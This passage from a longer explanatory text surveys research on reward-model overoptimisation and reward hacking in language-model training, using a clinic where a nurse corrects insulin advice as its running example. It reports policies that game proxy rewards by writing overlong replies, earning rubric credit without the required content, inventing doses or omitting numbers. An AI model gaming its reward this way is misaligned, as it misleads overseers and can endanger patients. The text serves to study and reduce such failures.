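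Errors like these waste effort without making the replies worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, quality rises by a fixed share of any rise in the score. They attribute falls in quality mainly to what happens outside the training data. If the longer drafts the nurse saw were always better, the reward model may learn that length is good and keep rewarding it in replies ten times as long. The policy then moves towards very long replies because they score best. Each update can take it further from the data, where the errors are larger, and training selects the largest of them.

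### The curves

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

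They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio in the KL penalty, in units called nats. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a describes the initial gain and b how quickly the errors catch up with it. For best-of-n sampling, the formula has d in place of log d, with different values of a and b. An invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.4 looks like this:

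| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (the peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is always 2.7 times as far out. The proxy reward keeps growing roughly in proportion to d, so an engineer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress until d = 12.2, where the policy is no better than before training.

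Larger reward models had a smaller b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raises it from 1.8 to 3.1. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help. A clinic with only a few hundred edits may therefore have too little data, though it would start from a much better language model than was available in 2022.

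The experiment also leaves out labelling errors. The large model's labels were correct by definition, but a nurse sometimes leaves a dangerous dose uncorrected, so her patients could fare worse than we would expect from the curve for her labels.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which skip the separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well. So engineers can't avoid overoptimisation by leaving out the reward model, and they shouldn't rely on the formula to predict exactly where a policy will peak.

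Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true rewards of possible replies are independent and normally distributed, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K the KL divergence the engineers allow, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, K or the logarithm, sets the limit. With little data, a larger K therefore adds risk and no benefit. Take a clinic with 300 comparisons and, generously, p = 1. The logarithm is 6.4, so moving the policy more than about 6 nats would be hard to justify. The ceiling also rises very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises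 it by less than 40%.

In their experiments, the peak reward grew with the square root of log M almost exactly as predicted, although in several tests log M itself fitted the results nearly as well. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training a policy. Nurses' edits could also carry more information than comparisons, so the figure of 6 nats is a rough guide.

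### When a KL penalty helps

The curves suggest that a KL penalty should help if it stops the policy near the peak. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty's effect resembled early stopping, since the true reward at a given KL distance was the same with or without it. They caution that this result could depend heavily on their settings. If it holds generally, engineers still need an expert reward to know where to stop.

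Whether the penalty can work at all depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. Errors are light-tailed if large ones become exponentially rare, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they die out more slowly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence while being no better than the reference model. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

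Suppose the reference model writes a text that scores above t with probability 1/t², so that one text in 100 million scores above 10,000. A new policy copies the reference model 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise writes one of these texts. Its average score rises by about 10 points or more, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.01 nats, and nearly all patients get the same replies as before. Rarer texts with even higher scores would give the same gain with less divergence, so raising β doesn't prevent this. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

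Kwa and colleagues also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises real quality without limit. In two open reward models they examined, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A deliberate search for high-scoring texts found nothing worth exploiting, since writing the best one 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03 points. A designer can also rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward.

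Independence is harder to secure, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably lack it. If a reward model favours invented insulin doses, for example, its error is tied to a harmful feature, and the policy would learn to invent doses even if the scores were light-tailed.

### Simulated blood-glucose control

The usual penalty has another weakness when the effects of many small actions add up. Two studies demonstrate the wider problem in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy monitors blood glucose and sets the insulin dose. The simulator is built on one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Engineers wrote the rewards by hand, without a coach or a learned reward model, so the studies test only the optimisation step, but the true reward is known exactly.

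In Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the proxy was a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The true objective was the expected cost to a patient with little money, at 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit and 0.32 dollars for a unit of insulin. Larger policies reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. An emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger policies were using a great deal of insulin for small reductions in risk. Many doctors would approve of that trade, so the example is good evidence that a proxy can improve while the true objective gets worse, but weaker evidence that patients would suffer.

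In their four simulated environments, more capable policies often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. Gao and colleagues found no such pattern in language models, where policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. So it is unclear whether a clinic that upgrades its language model should expect more overoptimisation from the same reward model.

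*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed the roles, using the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that put more emphasis on saving money on insulin. The results are medians over five training runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| Training | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
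| Proxy, KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy scored about eight times worse than the starting policy. The usual KL penalty prevented this, but the trained policy was then no better than the starting one. This penalty compares the doses that the two policies would give in the same situation, so a policy that always gives slightly less insulin looks almost identical to the starting one. But over a day, these small reductions can move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties that also compare the resulting glucose levels detect this. Training with the best of them achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

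The χ² (chi-squared) penalty punishes very unusual behaviour much more heavily than KL does, and it comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the policy has to move to χ² = 4 for the same proxy gain, the lower bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

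Laidlaw and colleagues, however, report each penalty at its best strength, judged by the true reward, and a clinic would need expert rewards to find that strength. The difference between the two kinds of penalty would matter for an insulin pump or a long conversation, but it disappears for a chatbot that writes a single reply, because its action doesn't affect which situation comes next.

### Policies that exploit medical rubrics

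A rubric is a checklist of criteria for a good reply, such as "asks when the patient last injected". During training, a language model judges each reply against the criteria and adds up the points to give the reward. This can save experts time, because they write or edit the checklist once instead of scoring every reply.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is the most thorough test of what happens next. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical prompts with machine-generated checklists. They then tested it on HealthBench, measuring "coverage" with criteria specific to each case and "appropriateness" with physician-written consensus criteria for whether a reply gets the main decision right. They did not use the consensus criteria in training, and they scored the replies with a different language model from the one used in training.

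Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in verbose text. Most of the decline came early, with appropriateness falling by about 20 points within the first 50 of 300 steps in a repeat of the training.

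Under a sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether to go to hospital, and the reminder is far easier to write. The researchers checked this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation cost only 0.9. They then changed one thing at a time, with these averages over three training runs:

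| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

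Shorter answers were no more appropriate, so verbosity alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. Imitating good answers from the same source raised appropriateness to 66.3, which suggests that the data were sound and the reward caused the problem.

Changing how the points are combined clearly helps, but even the best version recovers less than 40% of the loss. Part of the gap may reflect a trade-off, since the untrained model gave cautious answers that met few of the detailed criteria. However, when two language models compared answers without a rubric, they chose the untrained model's answers over those of the model trained on the sum in 66% and 94% of pairs. No clinician scored the answers in this comparison.

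*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) comes closer to showing a policy exploiting experts' own criteria, because it used HealthBench for training. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthBench's case-specific criteria as written by physicians. The reward rose during training while the scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. To find out why, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the required content. One training judge, GPT-4o-mini, still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. However well a physician words a criterion requiring a warning about active insulin, the policy can learn to omit the warning if the judge awards the points anyway.

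A better judge reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked the criteria for which a medical policy had started to receive credit. With a weak judge, the share of these credits that all three members of a stronger panel rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Yet even after training with the strong judge, models that judged the replies without a rubric preferred the untrained policy, on 78.4% of prompts according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The trained policy's replies had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

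Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that omit important failures, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the summing of points. The two explanations are compatible, since regrouping the same criteria recovered only a third of the lost appropriateness and missing criteria could explain much of the rest. Experts can help supply the missing criteria. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that rubrics edited by doctors gave better results than the machine-written drafts and reduced the exploitation of vague items.

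Rubric training can also damage abilities that the rubric doesn't measure. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs, which used criteria that three language models had agreed on, the score on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 6.3 to 32.7, but accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 87% to 45%. Accuracy on that test was 75% with their full method, which also penalises wrong statements and compares tied answers directly.

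### Why corrections carry a special risk

None of these studies fitted a reward model to a coach's corrections, so the extra risk is an inference from how corrections are collected. A nurse corrects the mistakes that the current policy makes. Once training has removed those mistakes, the reward model has to score a policy that makes different mistakes, which she may never have had a reason to correct.

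Suppose the current policy recommends insulin too readily, and most of the nurse's edits delete advice to inject. The reward model may learn that less insulin is better. That rule works for the current drafts, but it would also favour telling a patient with type 1 diabetes to skip his long-acting insulin, which is dangerous. If the current policy gives that advice in one draft out of 1,000, a sample of 500 drafts has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. If the reward model overrates such replies by half a point and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies their odds by e⁵, about 148, and gives the dangerous advice in roughly one reply out of eight.

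Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward on what the starting policy does, but it can be wrong by any amount about things the starting policy hardly ever does. Comparisons between two of the policy's own drafts also rarely cover such behaviour. Corrections probably make the problem worse, because edit pairs leave out what the policy already does right, such as telling patients to keep taking their long-acting insulin.

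Corrections help here because they train the reward model on some good replies that the current policy would seldom write but that a successful policy will move towards. Comparisons alone might not include such replies. However, the corrections lack examples of the nurse's changes being taken too far. If the nurse has only ever added warnings, the training data has no pair in which a reply with six warnings is marked worse than a reply with one.

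Engineers can collect new corrections as the policy changes, or lower the reward where several reward models disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a general formula for the second approach. Either way, engineers first need to notice the problem. Held-back edits won't reveal it, because they too correct the old policy's drafts, but it would show up if experts regularly scored the new policy's replies. If the proxy reward has risen since the last check and the expert scores have fallen, the engineers should go back to the earlier version of the policy.

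## How can uncertainty about the reward limit what the model learns from it?

A reward model gives every reply a single number, whether it learned from hundreds of similar edits or from none. Engineers would like scores with little support in the corrections to count for less. To find these scores, they usually train an ensemble of several reward models on the same corrections, starting each from different random numbers, and measure how much the scores for a reply differ. The models should agree where the corrections make clear what a good reply looks like, and elsewhere they extrapolate differently. The spread of their scores therefore serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more corrections would reduce.

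### Three reward models and three drafts

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning the scores r₁ to r_k into one reward:

| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mean | m = (1/k) · Σ r_i |
| Worst case | the lowest r_i |
| Variance penalty | m − λ · (1/k) · Σ (r_i − m)² |

Suppose a clinic has three reward models, and its policy writes three drafts to the man whose blood sugar is high after lunch. Draft A asks him to phone the clinic. Draft B explains how to allow for the insulin still active in his body, a subject few of the nurse's edits covered. Draft C states the size and time of his last injection, which he never mentioned.

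| Draft | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.5, 2.4, 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Draft B has a higher mean score than draft A, because one model's very high score outweighs another's very low one. A ranks higher under the worst-case rule and under the variance penalty, which would favor A at any λ above 0.2. But once draft C is available, it ranks first under every rule. All three models learned from the same edits, in which the nurse had added doses she knew from phone calls, so they make the same mistake and their scores for C agree.

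Coste and colleagues measured how well the rules reduce overoptimisation. As in Gao's experiments, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. They trained ensembles of five smaller models that differed only in their random seeds, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 replies, every rule beat a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but taking the worst case or penalising variance did not. In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also greatly reduced its performance.

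Engineers who use these rules have to check that the reward models' scores are on the same scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the Bradley-Terry loss lets each reward model add its own constant to all the scores for a given message. If the clinic's third model took 5 points off every reply to this man, the worst-case rule would use only that model's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

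### Lowering the reward or shrinking the update

Engineers can use uncertainty about the reward in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, which changes which behaviour scores best, or they can shrink the updates from uncertain samples so that the policy learns less from them.

Some training methods make a reply more likely when it scores above the average of its group. If the group contains only drafts A and B, B's mean score is 0.25 above the average and A's is 0.25 below, so training makes B more likely. With the variance penalty, A is 0.38 above the average and B is 0.38 below, so training makes A more likely. If the engineers instead keep the mean scores but shrink B's update to a tenth, B's advantage falls to 0.025. It is still positive and A's is still negative, so the policy still moves towards B, but more slowly.

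Multiplying an advantage by a positive weight can't change its sign, so the reply with the highest mean score keeps gaining probability until the policy writes almost nothing else. With a KL penalty, the weight has some effect on the final policy, because the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model and a smaller weight leaves it closer to that model. Early stopping has a similar effect.

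Smaller updates therefore suit random errors, which would average out over many samples. But a fixed reward model makes systematic errors, giving the same text the same wrong score every time, so a policy with smaller updates will still learn them, only more slowly. This is a reason for the clinic to prefer a penalty, if it can choose a sensible size for it.

### How large should the penalty be?

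Coste and colleagues tuned λ and found that 0.5 worked best when they picked from many replies. Hahami and colleagues (2026) instead derive a value for it. They use a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of possible rewards for each reply, with mean μ and variance σ². The mean and variance can come from an ensemble or from a single model with a Bayesian last layer, which tracks uncertainty only in that layer.

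The derivation imagines an adversary who wants the reward to be as low as possible. The adversary may replace the model's distribution with a worse one, but pays a price t for every nat of KL divergence from the original. If the distribution is normal, the best move is to slide it down by some distance δ without changing its shape. This lowers the average reward by δ and costs t · δ²/(2σ²), so the pessimistic reward is the smallest value of

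μ − δ + t · δ² / (2σ²).

The minimum is at δ = σ²/t, and substituting it gives

pessimistic reward = μ − σ² / (2t).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2t), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to t = 1. Without the assumption of a normal distribution, the general formula for an ensemble is

−t · log[(1/k) · Σ exp(−r_i / t)].

The formula approaches the mean score as t grows and the lowest score as t shrinks. The three rules that Coste and colleagues tested are therefore special cases or approximations of it, and they differ in how much freedom they give the imaginary adversary.

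The normal approximation fails when t is small. With t = 0.5, it gives draft B a value of −0.04, which is lower than any of the three models' scores, while the general formula gives 1.14. Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify a value below the lowest one, but they still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles.

They also set t equal to β, the strength of the KL penalty, so there is no extra number to tune. This seems a poor default. With β at 0.1, λ becomes 5, ten times the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues, and draft B falls to −10.2. The general formula gives 0.71. The comparison with Coste's value is rough because scores from different reward models aren't on the same scale, but a clinic would be wise to use the general formula or to set t separately, which Hahami and colleagues allow. Their paper is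 purely theoretical and doesn't test which choice trains a better policy. It also gives a reason to distrust any penalty based on only a few models. With normally distributed scores, a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of 71%, and one estimated from three has a typical error of 100%.

### A stronger KL penalty for uncertain replies

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward as it is and change the KL penalty instead. For each reply that the policy writes, their algorithm takes these steps:

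1. Score the reply with the ensemble, and record the mean r and the variance σ².
2. Multiply the log ratio in the usual KL penalty by σ² and subtract the result from r.
3. Update the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The quantity to raise is therefore

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

Under this rule, the penalty for making a reply more likely is larger when its reward is uncertain, but there is no penalty if the policy writes the reply as often as the reference model does. The ordinary variance penalty, by contrast, pushes the policy away from uncertain replies even when the reference model already wrote them and the nurse was happy with them.

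The method aims to reduce the risk that training makes a policy worse. In a toy problem with three possible actions, Banerjee and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of noisy reward estimates. Policies that ignored the uncertainty did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for those that used it. They then trained 80 small language models (GPT-2) each way, with an ensemble of ten reward models, and judged them with a larger reward model. The average reward was about the same (0.31 with ordinary training and 0.34 with the new method), but the share of policies that did worse than the starting one fell from 29% to 5%. A clinic would care a great deal about that difference because it trains its policy only once or twice.

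The cause of the improvement is less clear. In Banerjee and colleagues' published algorithm, ordinary training applies a penalty of strength 1 to every reply, while the new method sets the strength to the variance. In six other comparisons, a language model gave each text an interval of scores between 1 and 100, and an interval 30 points wide has a variance of 75. The penalty could therefore be many times stronger overall, and a policy that hardly changes can't get much worse. Comparing the new method with ordinary training under an equally strong but uniform penalty would show how much of the benefit comes from knowing which replies are uncertain. The six comparisons also defined the true reward as the midpoint of the interval, so we can learn little from them about errors in a learned reward.

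### Conformal intervals inside GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, has the policy write several replies to the same message. It then computes the advantage of each as

(r_i − m) / s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. One wild score can distort the whole group. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give the case of a prompt that asked for a brief and practical tip. A concise, useful answer scored 8, and a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scored 20. The four answers in the group had a mean of 9, so the long one got an advantage of +1.66 and the useful one got −0.15.

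Their method, UARM, gives each score an error bar and uses it to shrink the update:

1. Train the reward model to predict quantiles of the rating, such as the value that the true rating has a 10% chance of falling below.
2. Use ratings held back from training to set the width of the intervals, so that they contain the true rating at least 90% of the time. This is conformal prediction, and it doesn't assume that the errors follow any particular distribution.
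3. Convert the width of each reply's interval into a noise variance v_i.
4. Subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores. The remainder, S², estimates the real differences between the replies.
5. Use the advantage [S² / (S² + v_i)] · (r_i − m) / S.

Suppose that in the example the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others. The group's variance is about 44 and the average noise variance is about 26, which leaves about 18 for S². The long answer's weight is then 0.15, and its advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.40. This is an improvement, but the useful answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22. The method still measures every reply against the distorted mean of 9, so training continues to discourage the better answer and encourage the worse one. A large enough penalty on the long answer's score would have lowered the mean and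 reversed the signs of both advantages.

Pan and colleagues tested only how well a reward model's uncertainty estimates identify its unreliable predictions. For each method, they selected the half of the test replies with the least uncertain predictions and measured how well the method predicted the ratings of those replies. On three datasets, UARM explained 54%, 79% and 98% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best alternatives and 36%, 56% and 85% for a model without uncertainty estimates. Pan and colleagues claim less reward hacking in their abstract, but they report no reinforcement learning experiments and leave these to future work.

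Conformal prediction would also be a poor fit for a coach's corrections, because it needs numerical ratings and edits don't provide them. The nurse would have to score a few hundred replies in addition to making corrections. The 90% guarantee holds only for replies like those in the held-back set, so the intervals are least reliable once the policy has changed a lot, which is when the clinic most needs them.

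### Larger steps when a coach is present

Gaussian Process Coach, the algorithm proposed in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, uses uncertainty in the opposite direction. It takes larger steps where it knows less. Like the COACH algorithm it builds on, it receives only "more" or "less" from the coach. Two Gaussian processes, models that become less certain the further an input is from past data, predict the right action and the coach's feedback. When the coach presses a key, the action changes by

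σ_policy(s) + σ_coach(s, a) + c,

where the first two terms are the models' uncertainties in situation s, a is the current action and c is a small constant.

Say a learner car turns the wheel 10 degrees at a bend where the instructor has never intervened. If the uncertainties are 3 and 2 degrees and c is 0.5, one press of "more" increases the angle to 15.5 degrees. If the instructor keeps pressing "more", each press moves the angle to values without feedback, so σ_coach stays high and the steps stay large. Once the instructor starts to alternate between "more" and "less", the angle returns to values that already have feedback, and the steps shrink.

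This is consistent with UARM because the two cases involve uncertainty about different things. At the bend, the algorithm is unsure what to do and a reliable coach has just told it, so it should learn a lot from the correction. In GRPO, the policy should learn little from the reward model's score because the score is uncertain.

The algorithm also uses this uncertainty to time its requests for feedback, asking more often when σ_coach is high for the action it is about to take. Its designers chose uncertainty about the action over uncertainty about the situation because one key press doesn't reveal the best angle, so the algorithm may still need several more at a familiar bend. They tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a simulated teacher who was wrong 10% of the time. With the same amount of feedback, the algorithm learned faster when uncertainty triggered the requests.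 Adaptive steps also helped, but the fixed steps they were compared with were about ten times as large on average and may have been too big. Four people taught the algorithm in other tests, but none of them tried the version that requests feedback.

A clinic could use its ensemble in the same way and send drafts like B to the nurse, but the evidence for language is less encouraging. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing training examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. The clinic would also never send draft C to the nurse this way, because the models agree about it.

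### Mistakes that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much the members of an ensemble differ. They trained a language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. But two reward models from different pretrained models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best. Reward models from the same pretrained model agreed more often and tended to overrate the same replies.

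This explains why ensembles reduce reward hacking. A reply that exploits a quirk in one model usually won't exploit the others if their quirks differ. When the researchers used a single reward model to pick the best of many summaries, its choice beat the untrained policy's summary 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained model and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the fall in quality described in the previous section was most common with single models and least common with ensembles of separately pretrained models.

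But even those ensembles didn't stop it. In the data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were in list format. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were. Summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary without numbers has fewer claims to get wrong. A clinic's policy that learned to do this would omit doses and times. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this is because ensembles are good at detecting uncertainty about close calls, but far from the training data all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

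Adding more models would not solve this. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy trained on the mean of n reward models approaches the policy that their shared average reward would produce, and that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 4 models to 16 halves the effect of their separate errors. But if the models on average reward replies for stating a dose, the larger ensemble teaches the policy to state one more consistently.

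Afrin and Shihab put a number on the overlap. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Four language-model judges in their tests were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal a shared error. Draft C's scores would be 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9 whether its quality were 3 and the models were nearly right, or its quality were 0 and every model overrated it by about 3 points. Telling these cases apart requires a judgement from outside the ensemble, which in the clinic means an expert reward.

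Experts make errors too, and these can look like errors of the ensemble. If the nurse accidentally scores a good draft too low, all three models seem to have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab propose having two independent judges score the same replies and counting an error only if it shows up against both sets of scores. This remedy fails if the two judges tend to make the same errors, as two nurses trained at the same clinic might. Afrin and Shihab's figure of 1.5 came from a comparison with one other learned judge, so it may overstate the overlap.

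A few such checks can catch a large error but can't prove that none exists. If the nurse looks at ten of the highest-scoring drafts and finds invented doses in eight, the engineers know enough to stop. But when Afrin and Shihab tried to use 80 pairs of answers to calculate a guaranteed limit on the damage, the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

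Separately pretrained models would not help with draft C either. They make different errors where the data are ambiguous, but the nurse's ungrounded edits are misleading, so every model trained on them learns the same error. Filtering out those edits should help more than adding models.

### What caution costs

The ensemble's disagreement about draft B shows only that B's quality is uncertain. B may well be the best reply, because only it warns about active insulin. The models disagree because that subject rarely comes up, so few of the edits they were trained on covered it. A penalty for uncertainty therefore falls most heavily on replies that deal with rare dangers. It favours "please phone the clinic", which appeared hundreds of times in every model's training data. If the clinic is closed, that reply leaves the man without the warning.

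Corrections make the problem worse in one respect, because the new content that makes them valuable also makes reward models' scores diverge. Too large a penalty on that divergence would keep the policy close to its old behavior.

The worst-case rule also becomes more cautious with every model that engineers add. If the models' scores for a reply follow a normal distribution, the lowest of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54. Adding models would therefore make the clinic treat the reply as worse, even if it was no less certain about it.

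In practice, the cautious rules have brought little benefit over the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the worst case did worse overall, while the mean was best or close to it, although caution helped slightly with their smaller reward models. Afrin and Shihab had ensembles of five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The mean chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time, and the other ways of combining all five judges did so 9.2% to 10.8% of the time, with no reliable difference. The test could have detected only a large difference, because the model that wrote the answers was right 3% of the time. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report more reward hacking after more conservative initial training, but they tried only three settings and their measurements partly contradict their explanation.

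Coste and colleagues found more benefit from caution, particularly with noisy labels. A clinic with a few hundred edits from a busy nurse is probably closer to their noisy condition, so a variance penalty seems reasonable if it is mild enough that a reply with a high mean score can still rank first when the models disagree moderately. Drafts like B should go to the nurse to resolve the disagreement.

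### Expert disagreement is not missing data

The reward models in an ensemble can also disagree because the experts disagreed. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, the variance among their reward models was much higher from the start of training. With little data, each model fits the contradictory labels differently, and the resulting disagreement looks like epistemic uncertainty.

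Some methods deliberately combine the reward model's uncertainty with disagreement among people. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures ensemble disagreement and the variability of human annotations separately, then merges them into one filter that discounts the reward. The paper reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in decision-making and control tasks. The annotation noise in its tests was random, so discounting it makes sense. Banerjee and colleagues went further in the six comparisons that used a language model as judge. They told the judge to represent a diverse population and to widen its interval of scores if people would strongly disagree, so their method held the policy back wherever opinions differed.

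But the three psychiatrists disagreed systematically about boundaries, so more labels would not remove the disagreement. Penalising replies they disagreed on would favour bland ones.

A set of distributional reward models can keep expert disagreement apart from a shortage of data. If model i predicts a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² for the scores that experts would give a reply, then

total variance = average of the σ_i² + variance of the μ_i.

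The first term reflects expert disagreement and the second epistemic uncertainty, and more ratings shrink only the second. Suppose half of a counselling service's experts score a reply 10 and the other half score it 0. After enough ratings, every model predicts a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so the first term is 25 and the second is close to zero. An ordinary ensemble, which predicts only the means, would show almost no spread and so would not reveal the disagreement. UARM's intervals, by contrast, have to contain individual ratings, so they would stay wide however much data the service collected, and the model being trained would keep learning little from that reply.

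Predicted variances can be wrong, so a service should also have two or more experts judge some of the same replies independently. What it should do next depends on both kinds of agreement:

| | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models disagree | Collect more corrections of this kind, and lower the reward until they arrive | Choose which approach to follow, then collect corrections that follow it |
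| Reward models agree | Compare their scores with the experts', since the models may share an error | Hand the case to a person, or train a separate reward for each approach |

Only in the top left cell does a penalty for uncertainty do the job its designers intended.

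## How much does coaching help robots and driving agents?

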